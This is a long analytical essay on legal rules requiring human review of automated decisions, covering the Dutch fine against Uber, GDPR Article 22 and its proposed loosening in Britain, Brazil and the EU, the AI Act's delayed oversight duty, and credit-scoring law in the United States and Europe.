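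The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The AP found that Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the systems removed the driver permanently. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

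The AP also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these automated decisions. The AP says Uber has since stopped both violations. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first.

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports a weaker claim, that Uber no longer makes permanent deactivations by software alone.

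The figure of 126 doesn't settle much because it covers only one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total. The appeal may resolve the factual disagreement about permanent deactivations. Even if Uber wins that point, the temporary suspensions remain at issue, and its public defence of those seems to be that they were short, rather than that a person made them. The court may therefore have to decide how long a driver must be locked out of work before the effect is significant.

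The size of the fine reflects Uber's turnover more than the number of drivers. PPC Land calculates that it is about 1.85% of the company's 2025 worldwide turnover of €44.5 billion, and the legal maximum is 4%. The fine could easily shrink. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. That share includes unresolved challenges, so it doesn't measure Uber's chance of winning.

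This case was easier than the 2023 one in one respect: the AP found no human intervention at all, so it did not have to decide whether a reviewer's work was meaningful. If Uber had used token reviewers, the AP would have needed evidence about their work, as the Amsterdam court did.

A Dutch class action could extend the rule considerably. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimants argue that Uber also breaches Article 22 when it uses software to set a driver's pay for each trip and choose who is offered it. Although a company can plausibly have someone check every dismissal, it can't do the same for every trip without keeping passengers waiting too long. If the claim succeeds, Uber would have to bring these decisions within an exception or redesign the system.

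### Review scores for the three versions

These scores use the French law as it stood on 1 January 1980, the directive as adopted in 1995, and the GDPR with binding rulings up to 5 December 2026.

| Part | French law | Article 15 | Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Timing | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** | **5** |

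Coverage stays at 1, but the reason changes. The French law and the directive applied only to decisions that evaluated a person's conduct or character. The GDPR dropped that condition but lets national laws exempt whole classes of decision.

The trigger scores 1 in all three versions because each applies a test of what the decision was based on, and a signature alone adds no new basis. This is only an interpretation of the wording for the two older versions, but the Amsterdam appeal ruling supports it for the GDPR.

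Most of the change is in when a person must be involved. The French law required some basis besides automated processing before a decision was made, which in practice meant a person's judgement. Under the directive, a firm that relied on a contract owed safeguards only to people who did not get what they had asked for. The directive listed a chance to give their views as one example of a safeguard, but it did not guarantee human review. Bygrave assumed that whoever was responsible for the decision would have to consider any views people could give, and a scorer who accepted that could raise the directive's mark to 1. The GDPR guarantees human review on request when the decision relies on contract or consent.

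None of the texts describes what a reviewer must do, so quality scores 0. This is the most debatable score for Article 22. According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, the Amsterdam ruling specifies what genuine human involvement should include. A scorer who applied that standard to reviews on request could give quality a 1, bringing the total to 6.

The directive required countries to provide penalties and a remedy in court, so it gets full marks for enforcement even though FIDIS found no case law. The French law's score of 1 is slightly high, since the CNIL could warn an organisation or report an offence but had no listed power to fine.

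### Enforcement as automation became ordinary

The total is the same in 2026 as in 1980, but enforcement has increased. FIDIS found no case law under Article 15. Under Article 22, drivers won a reinstatement order in 2021 and access to information in 2023, and the AP imposed its fine in 2026. Courts and regulators in Austria and Germany have also applied Article 22 since 2025, mostly in disputes over credit checks.

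The French commission of 1975 wrote of a "halo de mystère" around computers and hoped that openness and education would dispel it. Computers have since lost most of their mystery, but the rule has survived, which counts somewhat against the idea that familiarity weakens the demand for human review. However, this is only one rule, and its history concerns familiarity with computers in general rather than with automated decisions.

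Enforcement could have increased for reasons other than a change in public attitudes. The GDPR let regulators base fines on a company's worldwide turnover. Organisations such as the Ligue des droits de l'Homme could combine many small grievances into one complaint. There were also far more automated decisions to complain about, so the number of cases could rise even if any one decision remained very unlikely to be punished. Dutch regulators imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023, according to European figures that PPC Land cites.

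Enforcement also lags years behind the conduct it punishes. The first incidents in the Uber case date from 2018, the complaint from 2020 and the fine from 2026, with the appeal still to come. Penalties announced around 2030 will mostly concern systems that companies are running now. If regulators lost interest in human review tomorrow, the number of fines might not fall for several years. A drop in new investigations would be an earlier sign.

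## Recording attempts to loosen the rule in Brazil, Britain and the European Union

Europe's rule against solely automated decisions has the same score in 2026 as the French rule it came from had in 1980, but governments have tried to loosen it. Britain rewrote its version in 2025, and the European Commission is now trying to rewrite the EU's. Their reasons matter as much as the results, because a rule loosened to cut costs is poor evidence that familiarity weakens the demand for human review.

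### Brazil's review without a human

Brazil's 2018 data protection law borrowed heavily from the GDPR. In the usual account, Article 20 at first let people ask a "natural person" to review a decision made by software alone. The government removed those words by provisional measure in December 2018, and Congress tried to restore a version of them. The president vetoed the change in July 2019, arguing that human review would burden start-ups and restrict credit. Brazilians could still ask for a review, but another program could carry it out.

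If this account is right, Brazil's review score fell to 0 because its law no longer required a human at any stage, and the stated reasons for the change were commercial. Nobody would have had a chance to use the original right, since the law took effect only in 2020. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, but later amendments could change that. Forecasters should leave Brazil unscored until someone has confirmed the sequence of events in the official gazette and checked the bill's current text.

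### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

British ministers first considered a more drastic reform than the one they passed. In 2021 a government taskforce on regulatory reform recommended deleting Article 22 of the GDPR from British law, largely because human review made automation costly. Most respondents to a later consultation opposed the idea, and in 2022 the government said it would keep a right to human review.

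The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* keeps that right but reverses the default. The old Article 22 barred software from taking significant decisions alone, with exceptions for contract, law and consent. The new Articles 22A to 22D allow it unless one of two restrictions applies.

Under the old rule, an employer with 60 applications for one job would have struggled to justify letting software reject 50 of them. Automated rejection was hardly necessary when a person could easily have read all 60, and regulators doubt that jobseekers can freely refuse consent to a possible employer. The employer can now let software send the 50 rejections, but it must tell applicants about the decisions and provide human review for those who ask.

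The Act restricts automation of significant decisions based even partly on sensitive data. Software can make such a decision alone only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind it, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is also necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A life insurer whose software reads medical records therefore can't rely on the contract alone.

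The other restriction applies to organisations that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using personal data for purposes such as preventing crime or protecting children. They are excused from the usual requirement to weigh their interests against the person's, but in return they cannot leave a significant decision to software.

The British text is stronger than the EU's in one respect, because Article 22C requires human intervention on request for every significant decision that software makes alone, including those that a law authorises.

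Police and intelligence agencies have separate rules. The police safeguards cover only decisions with adverse effects, and a force can withhold them for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If it does, it must reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. A suspect then gets a human review without asking for one, though he may never hear about it. The test for intelligence agencies is much looser. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result, so a decision would seem to fall outside that definition even if the officer who could have stepped in never looked at it.

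Ministers can change the reach of the main rule by defining meaningful involvement and by declaring that certain kinds of decision are or are not significant. If a regulation declared that a recruiter who glances at a ranked list before the rejections go out is meaningfully involved, the employer in the example would owe the 50 rejected applicants no review, although the wording of Article 22C would remain the same.

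Ministers have less freedom over the safeguards. They can add new ones, specify how existing ones must work and rule out inadequate measures, but they cannot use these regulations to amend Article 22C. Parliament's approval is a limited check, because by convention both Houses accept or reject regulations without amending them. A minister's regulation would override the ICO's criteria for reviewers.

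Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the law tightened instead. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, describes AI that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause and profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also warned that people often do not know when AI affects them, which makes review on request useless to them. Article 22C requires organisations to tell them, but an organisation that wrongly believes its reviewers are meaningfully involved will not think the requirement applies.

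The committee said the government's approach to AI focused on the benefits for growth. This is consistent with the taskforce's complaint, four years before the Act, about costs. Neither explanation requires the public to have become more comfortable with automated decisions.

### The Commission's wording of November 2025

The Commission's attempt is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data and technology laws. The proposal is now before the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft from February, keeps the Commission's wording for Article 22.

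The current article opens with a person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. The Commission's version instead begins by saying that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in three cases. These cases are the existing exceptions, but the Commission widened the one for contracts so that it would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

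The new opening changes less than it seems to, because "only" still forbids everything outside the three cases. The wording would also make it harder to argue that the article applies just to people who invoke it. But the article would lose a sentence describing the protection as people's right, which could matter when a court interprets a doubtful case.

The addition to the contract exception would loosen the rule the most. On the Article 29 Working Party's narrow reading of "necessary", a lender that refuses loans by software may fail the test today because a loan officer could make the decision instead. Under the Commission's wording, that possibility would no longer matter. The accompanying recital, an explanatory passage in the preamble, kept only a requirement that the lender use the least intrusive automated system when several are equally effective. "Necessary" would then mean little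 more than that the lender has to decide somehow before it can lend.

The Commission proposed to replace only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, so a refused applicant's right to human review and the limits on sensitive data would remain.

The main arguments for the change are cost and legal certainty. The preamble, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), promises to strengthen competitiveness and cut compliance costs, particularly for businesses. The Commission also said it did not intend to weaken protections. Lenders have a reasonable complaint about the present rule, because "necessary" is vague. A lender that misjudges how a court will read the word could find that thousands of its past refusals were unlawful.

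The preamble does mention the spread of technology, but as a reason for the EU's existing rules, describing digital law as having grown in response to the "rapidly growing footprint of digital technologies". On that account, wider use of technology led to more regulation, whereas the familiarity theory predicts less.

Campaigners specifically opposed the change to Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, calls the article one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that trade unions and consumer organisations criticised the package more broadly.

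European data protection regulators issued a joint opinion on the proposal in February 2026. The objection White describes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* concerned a different amendment, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. That amendment drew more attention than the clause about contracts, probably because it would have affected nearly everything in the GDPR.

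### Out in February, back in April

The Council's first draft, in February 2026, dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22. EDRi welcomed the decision in March in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A forecaster who stopped following the negotiations then would have recorded a defeat for the Commission.

In April the amendment returned in a milder form. Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2026, explained the new version in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Several governments had asked for a compromise on the article. The new text kept the ban, its limited exceptions and the language of individual rights, but moved the looser reading of "necessary" from the article to recital 38. Under that recital, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to take it.

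The Council's draft of 22 June takes the same approach. It rearranges Article 22 into three paragraphs but leaves the right to human intervention unchanged. Recital 38 adds that a company may use software alone even if a human could make the decision.

Moving a sentence from an article to a recital reduces its legal force, because recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its binding provisions. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council for moving many of the package's reforms out of the articles and leaving them to recitals and regulators' guidance. Recital 38 could still have a considerable effect, because the article does not define "necessary" and a judge could therefore follow the recital without contradicting the binding text. The refused borrower's lawyer could reply that the article's wording has not changed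 since 2016, and that Parliament and the Council would have amended it if they had wanted a different test.

Cyprus seems to have regarded the change as minor. In June it defended its draft against governments that thought the package did too little to simplify the law. Its long list of simplifications to the GDPR, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), does not include Article 22.

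Two other clauses in the June draft affect human review. One would excuse some businesses from giving customers the usual privacy information, but not businesses that make solely automated decisions. The other appears to let organisations refuse requests if they can show that the person making them intends abuse. The Commission aimed its version at requests for copies of personal data, but the Council's wording seems to cover requests for human intervention too. A lender might try to use it against an applicant who keeps asking for a review, although under the draft preamble repeated requests are not automatically excessive.

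### The mandate of 21 October 2026

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, under the Irish presidency. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany had wanted an assessment of the likely effects of the cookie rules. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it also thought the package protected trade secrets too weakly, but neither complaint concerned human review.

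The mandate probably keeps the June approach to Article 22, since none of White, Rudl and KIberblick mentions a change to it. This is weak evidence, because all three concentrate on AI training and cookies. Other parts of the text did change after June. The June draft had removed a proposed article on using personal data to develop AI, but KIberblick describes a new article on the same subject in the October mandate, so Article 22 could have changed as well. To forecast the final law, it would help to compare Article 22 and recital 38 in the published mandate with the June versions, and especially to check whether the words about contracts are in the article or the recital.

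Ireland's European affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, defended the agreement in the same terms as the Commission. In a statement that White quotes, he said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation".

The mandate is not law. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two institutions must then agree on a common text with the Commission's help. Parliament could remove recital 38, accept it or restore the Commission's wording.

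### The AI Act's postponed overseers

The EU has moved much faster on the AI Act, delaying Article 14's duty of human oversight without removing it. Developers can meet part of the duty by specifying measures for the organisation that uses the system, and that organisation must assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. The oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a system that ranks benefit claims would need closer attention than one that sorts post.

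The EU moved the start date for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies had complained that the technical standards they would use to show compliance were not ready.

The EU completed this change about eight months after the Commission proposed it. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026 and the member states confirmed it a week later. The new dates have applied since July. The amendments to Article 22 come from the same November 2025 package, but Parliament does not yet have a position on them. In March, national leaders asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of 2026, but the data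 part of the November package will almost certainly miss that deadline.

The postponement moved faster because companies would have had to comply from August 2026 if negotiators had failed. Article 22 has applied since 2018, so changing it involves no such deadline. Postponing the duty also took no existing protection away from anyone, because companies had not yet begun to perform it.

The delay still leaves some people with less protection. A jobseeker rejected by hiring software in early 2027 can rely on Article 22 if no person was meaningfully involved. If a recruiter with little training was involved, Article 14 will not require better review until December.

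### What the scores miss

The last column of this table scores the decisions that each change affects most, such as the employer's 50 rejections.

| Attempt | Position on 5 December 2026 | Overall score | Score for the most affected decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Articles 22A to 22D | In force | 5 before, 5 after | 6 before, 5 after |
| The Commission's Article 22 | Proposal | 5 now, 5 if enacted | 6 now, 5 if enacted |
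| The Council's June draft | Superseded by the October mandate | 5 now, 5 if enacted | 6 now, 6 unless courts follow recital 38 |
| Postponement of Article 14 | In force | No change | No change |

Britain's overall score stays at 5, although its reform clearly loosens the rule. The old Article 22 already earned only 1 point for timing because its exceptions let some organisations offer review on request. The reform gives many more organisations that option, but the score doesn't reflect how many can use it. A scorer who considered Article 22C broad in reach could raise coverage from 1 to 2, which would make the reform look like a strengthening.

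The score for an affected decision is more informative. Before the reform, a person had to be involved before the employer rejected the 50 applicants, which scored 2 points for timing. Now the applicants get review on request, which scores 1. Britain's reform should therefore count as a weakening in law for decisions that fell outside the old exceptions. Questions about future weakening should name the kind of decision as well as the statute, to capture reforms like this one.

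### Cost, familiarity and the form of the changes

Officials in both Britain and the EU argued for change on grounds of growth, cost and legal certainty. The Commission did not argue that people have grown used to automated decisions, or that software now decides better than they do. In its recital on Article 22, it accepts that a human could take the decision but treats this as irrelevant.

Stated reasons are an imperfect guide to motives, since few ministers would announce that voters have stopped caring about a right. Familiarity could also work indirectly, by reducing opposition until an old argument about costs succeeds. But opposition had visible effects in both Britain and the European Union. British ministers dropped the idea of deleting Article 22 and kept the right to human review that most respondents had defended. The Council took the Commission's wording out of Article 22 within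 about three months, and the wording that returned in April was weaker.

Cost also explains why these governments loosened the rules in the way they did. An employer with 60 applicants pays for 60 reviews if a person has to consider every application, but for only three if software rejects 50 applicants and three of them ask for a person. Abolishing review on request would save only those three reviews, and would cause a public fight over the part of the rule that people find easiest to understand.

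## Recording what happened in credit scoring

Lenders have scored borrowers by formula for about half a century, so consumer credit is a better test of the effect of familiarity than general experience with computers. If people stop wanting a human check once a machine becomes ordinary, that should be visible in credit law. But United States federal law never gave refused borrowers a right to a human reviewer, and the European Union created a new right to human review in 2023, after decades of scoring.

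### From past borrowers to a cut-off

A lender builds a score by comparing past borrowers who repaid with those who did not. Answers on the application earn points if they were more common among borrowers who repaid and lose points if they were more common among those who defaulted. The Federal Reserve (1976) described the method similarly when it proposed rules on scoring, with points for key questions weighted by the lender's past experience.

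Suppose 9,000 of a lender's last 10,000 borrowers repaid, which makes the odds of repayment 9 to 1. The lender starts every applicant at 500 points, and each additional 20 points doubles the odds. The points for an answer are 20 × log₂(share of repayers who gave it ÷ share of defaulters who gave it). In the invented figures below, 10% of repayers and 40% of defaulters had an earlier default on file. That ratio is one quarter, so an earlier default lowers the score by 40 points.

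| Question | Answer | Repayers | Defaulters | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default on credit file | Yes | 10% | 40% | −40 |
| | No | 90% | 60% | +12 |
| Time in current job | Under two years | 30% | 42% | −10 |
| | Two years or more | 70% | 58% | +5 |
| Existing credit limits in use | Over half | 20% | 40% | −20 |
| | Half or less | 80% | 60% | +8 |

Real scorecards have more questions, and statisticians adjust the points because the answers are correlated. For example, people who have defaulted are more likely to be near their credit limits.

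The cut-off depends on what the lender stands to gain and lose. If it makes £400 when a borrower repays and loses £7,200 when one doesn't, it needs 18 repayers for every defaulter to break even. Those odds are twice the average, so the cut-off is 520.

The woman with the stray default has been in her job for three years and uses little of her existing credit. She scores 473, and the software refuses her. Without the previous tenant's default, she would have scored 525 and got the loan. The arithmetic is right in both cases, so a better formula would not help her much, and someone has to find out whose default it is.

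### American statutes of the 1970s

Congress first regulated the data used in credit decisions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 required credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate, and to reinvestigate entries that consumers disputed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 regulated lenders, and at first banned only discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants the right to know the lender's reasons.

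Neither act required a person to look at an application, which makes sense because the problem Congress was trying to fix came from human judgement. Lenders had commonly discounted a wife's income or asked for her husband's signature, so a formula that left out sex could look like an improvement.

The duty to give reasons means a lender can't simply tell the woman in the example that her score was too low. Under Regulation B, the rules that implement the 1974 act, it has to give the principal reasons. The official commentary says the lender can find them by comparing her points on each question with the average applicant's. She is about 45 points below average on the default question and above average on the other two, so the lender would cite the default.

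Regulation B distinguishes validated credit scoring systems from all other methods of evaluating credit, whether human or automated. The commentary in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* applies the rules whether a lender evaluates credit "judgmentally or by use of a credit scoring system". A system qualifies as a scoring system only if its developer built it from data on comparable applicants, validated it by accepted statistical methods and keeps revalidating it. Any other method counts as judgmental. BankersOnline, a compliance site for banks, points out that this includes automated systems that fail the test. An unvalidated neural network is therefore in the same legal category as a loan officer's personal judgment.

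The distinction between validated and judgmental systems matters only for age. A validated system may award points for age as long as it does not penalise applicants aged 62 or over. In the Federal Reserve's example, if a lender gives its best age score to people between 55 and 60, a 65-year-old must get at least the same age score. A lender using a judgmental system cannot score age directly and can generally consider it only to work out something else that bears on repayment, such as how soon an applicant's income will fall at retirement. Regulators in the 1970s thus let lenders use age more freely in a tested formula than in a person's judgement, at a time when few borrowers had much experience of scoring.

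### Mortgage underwriting from the mid-1990s

Mortgages were a harder test for software, because the loans are larger and lenders had always paid underwriters to read the files. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, introduced automated underwriting in the mid-1990s. In *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization*, Passmore and Sparks (1997) wrote that analysts had been praising it for two years as a way to cut costs. Passmore and Sparks expected the software to make low-risk borrowers cheaper to identify and process, but thought it might save little on applicants who looked risky.

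The market developed roughly as they expected. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) reported that people still typically underwrote the weaker subprime loans. The software ignored rent and utility payments and could not assess applicants with little or no credit history. It also couldn't help if an underwriter entered the wrong data, and Credit Slips was already reporting concerns about fraud and sloppy work. Having a person read a file doesn't guarantee careful lending, as the losses on subprime loans soon afterwards showed.

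*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending: Good News for the Underserved*, a study of Freddie Mac's system, concluded that the software was more predictive and less discriminatory than traditional processing by people, according to Inside Mortgage Finance. Two of the study's authors worked for Freddie Mac, and Inside Mortgage Finance wrote that the result could affect new class actions against the company, so it needs independent support. The Philadelphia Fed (2022) provides a little, having found in newer data that automated underwriting seems to reduce discrimination in mortgage lending without eliminating it.

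All such comparisons are limited because researchers can see whether borrowers repaid, but not whether refused applicants would have. If the old underwriters wrongly turned away a whole group of people, researchers can learn little from completed loans about how well the software assesses that group.

In 2003 *Automated Underwriting*, a Freddie Mac paper on lower-income households by Gates, Waldron and Zorn, already described automated underwriting as "a tool of choice" for mortgage decisions. *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024) reports that almost all lenders now use automated underwriting for some part of their work.

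Gao and colleagues study a policy change at the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages and pays the lender when a borrower defaults. Human review is generally absent in American credit scoring, and the FHA is the main exception. In the usual account, it began requiring a human underwriter in 2013 for loans that combined a credit score below 620 with debt payments above 43% of income. It dropped the rule in 2016 and began sending some high-risk loans back to human underwriters in 2019. Counting this as a weakening would first require checking the dates against the FHA's own letters to lenders.

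If the account is right, familiarity is a poor explanation, since Americans did not become less used to mortgage software between 2016 and 2019. The agency's tolerance for risk is a more likely cause. Unlike the European rule, this one was meant to protect the insurer against bad loans. An applicant refused by software benefited only if a human underwriter happened to be more generous.

### Federal guidance on refusals by AI

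Complex models make it harder to give reasons, because nobody can read the points off a table. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender still owed specific reasons when a complex algorithm made the decision, so it could not use a model too opaque to supply them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms if those reasons failed to reflect the real ones. A lender whose model marked someone down for where she shopped would have to tell her that, even though no reason on the checklist matched.

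Neither circular remains in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and the second is among the 67 documents listed in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau argued that non-binding guidance creates no rights that anyone could rely on, and said it was cutting back enforcement that overlapped with the work of other regulators.

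Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the statute and Regulation B require it. But applicants no longer have a federal regulator publicly committed to interpreting that duty strictly for AI. This has plausibly weakened the duty to explain in practice, but it could not have weakened a right to human review, because federal law gave applicants no such right.

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), changes the provisions on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice which looks neutral can be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group. The rule also covers the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Civil rights organisations objected strongly when the changes were proposed. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity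 Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) said the changes conflicted with Congress's intent and would unfairly shut many people out of credit. Fifty years after the statute, Americans were still disputing who is refused credit and why, but there was little sign of a campaign to bring people back into credit decisions.

### The score as the decision

European law started from a general rule against solely automated decisions, which is now Article 22 of the GDPR. Credit agencies seemed to have a good way around it, because they only produced scores, and the banks that lent the money could say that their staff made the decisions.

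SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, relied on that division of labour. A consumer who had been refused a loan because of a SCHUFA score asked the agency how the scoring worked and demanded that it erase some data, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The dispute reached an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

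SCHUFA argued that any harm to the consumer came from the lender's independent choice, the National Law Review reports. The CJEU disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruling that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, explains that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court, which had said that lenders almost always refused credit when the score was too low.

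The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted, the consumer would have to ask the bank to explain a formula the bank had never seen, while the agency that knew the formula would not have to explain it to her.

This ruling bears on whether token reviewers can defeat human review requirements. Suppose a bank employs a clerk to confirm every refusal, and the clerk refuses everyone below the cut-off. The bank would say a person decided. Under the ruling, the automated decision happened earlier, when the agency produced the score, so the clerk's signature comes too late to matter. The relevant evidence is how often people with low scores still get loans, which is close to an override rate.

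The ruling doesn't apply if the lender gives real weight to other factors, so it leaves Article 22's trigger at 1 on the review score. The CJEU also left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether German data protection law provided a valid exception, as the law firm Heuking notes in *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023). If the score is the decision, an applicant would naturally ask the agency for human intervention. An employee there could remove the stray default from the woman's file but could not give her the loan.

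### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the next credit case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had reason to ask what had happened.

According to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, an Austrian court found in a final decision that the agency had breached the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2022, a court in Vienna asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her. The CJEU answered three years later in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

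The ruling, as quoted by datenschutz notizen, requires the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency does not have to hand over the algorithm, and a page of equations would probably not satisfy the duty. The judges suggested that telling a person how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For the woman with the stray default, that could be a single sentence saying that she scored 473 and would have scored 525 without the default.

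Agencies often answer such requests by citing trade secrets. After this ruling, an agency must submit any information it wants to keep secret to the authority or court, which can examine it in private and weigh the two sides' interests, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

This explanation is similar in content to the reasons an American lender must give, but its purpose is different. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the explanation must let the person understand the automated decision and challenge it. Under the GDPR, she can challenge it before a human. An American applicant gets reasons in the refusal notice or on request, but she can then only correct her file and apply again.

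### The right to human intervention in the Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit goes further than either ruling, because it puts the duty on the lender and applies even if the software only contributed to the assessment. The 2008 directive it replaced gave refused applicants no comparable right. The European Parliament and Council justified the new right on the grounds that a credit assessment can determine whether someone gets housing, electricity or a phone. They did not claim that scoring software was inaccurate, so evidence that it has improved would not directly rebut their argument.

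Article 18 also requires a lender that refuses an application to inform the applicant of the refusal without delay and, where applicable, to tell her that the assessment used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. Someone who has never heard of Article 22 should therefore learn of this right when she is refused.

The text gives much less detail about what happens next, and doesn't specify what authority the reviewer needs or how long the review may take. The preamble states that a review need not lead to a loan, and Article 18 forbids lending unless the assessment shows that the borrower is likely to repay. Even a sympathetic reviewer therefore can't approve the woman's loan just because her story is convincing, and needs evidence that the default isn't hers. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, doubts that these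 guarantees will help consumers much.

The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, including interest-free "buy now, pay later" purchases, but excludes mortgages. Someone refused €60 of credit for a pair of shoes can therefore demand a human review, even if a shop assistant made the final decision. A refused homebuyer has far more at stake but only the narrower protection of the GDPR, so legislators were not sorting decisions by their stakes.

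That oddity is also the most likely target of a future exemption. A proper review could easily cost more than the shop would earn on the shoes, and the directive has no equivalent of Colorado's "commercially reasonable" condition. Retailers are already complaining about costs in general. The day before the rules took effect, the Austrian trade association Handelsverband welcomed the protection against excessive debt but warned of expensive bureaucracy (*EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie*, 2026).

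Countries have been slow to apply the directive. They had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them a year later. In January 2026 the Commission sent formal letters to 23 governments that had missed the first date. On 1 October it gave two more months to 16 of them, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). That deadline has passed, so the Commission can take the remaining governments to the CJEU and ask for fines.

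Austria implemented the directive through a new consumer credit act. The German consumer centre Verbraucherzentrale NRW explains the new rights in *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*. Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported on 21 November that Spain had missed the date. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists France as having finished implementation in September 2025, but the Commission still counted it as late 13 months later. Vixio may have counted the main law while the Commission was waiting for a smaller measure.

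A refused applicant in Spain can't use Article 18 against a private lender until the Spanish parliament writes the directive into national law, though she keeps her rights under the GDPR. The delay is poor evidence of resistance to human review, because it affects the whole directive, including its rules on advertising and early repayment. Stronger evidence would be a government adopting everything else but leaving out the right to human review.

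### Why familiar scores led to different laws

United States federal consumer credit law has a review score of 0 for both 1977 and today. The European directive scores about 4, up from 0 for its predecessor. It gets 2 points for its trigger and 1 each for timing and enforcement. It gets none for quality, and none for coverage because it deals with one kind of decision.

Familiarity with scoring differed somewhat between the United States and France. Many Americans can quote their own score, whereas France has no national register of ordinary loans from which an agency could calculate scores. Americans' familiarity is unlikely to explain why they never demanded a reviewer, because Congress had settled the matter by 1976, when scoring was still new to most borrowers. Familiarity can at most have helped to keep the law as it was, and it did not stop the EU from adding a requirement in 2023.

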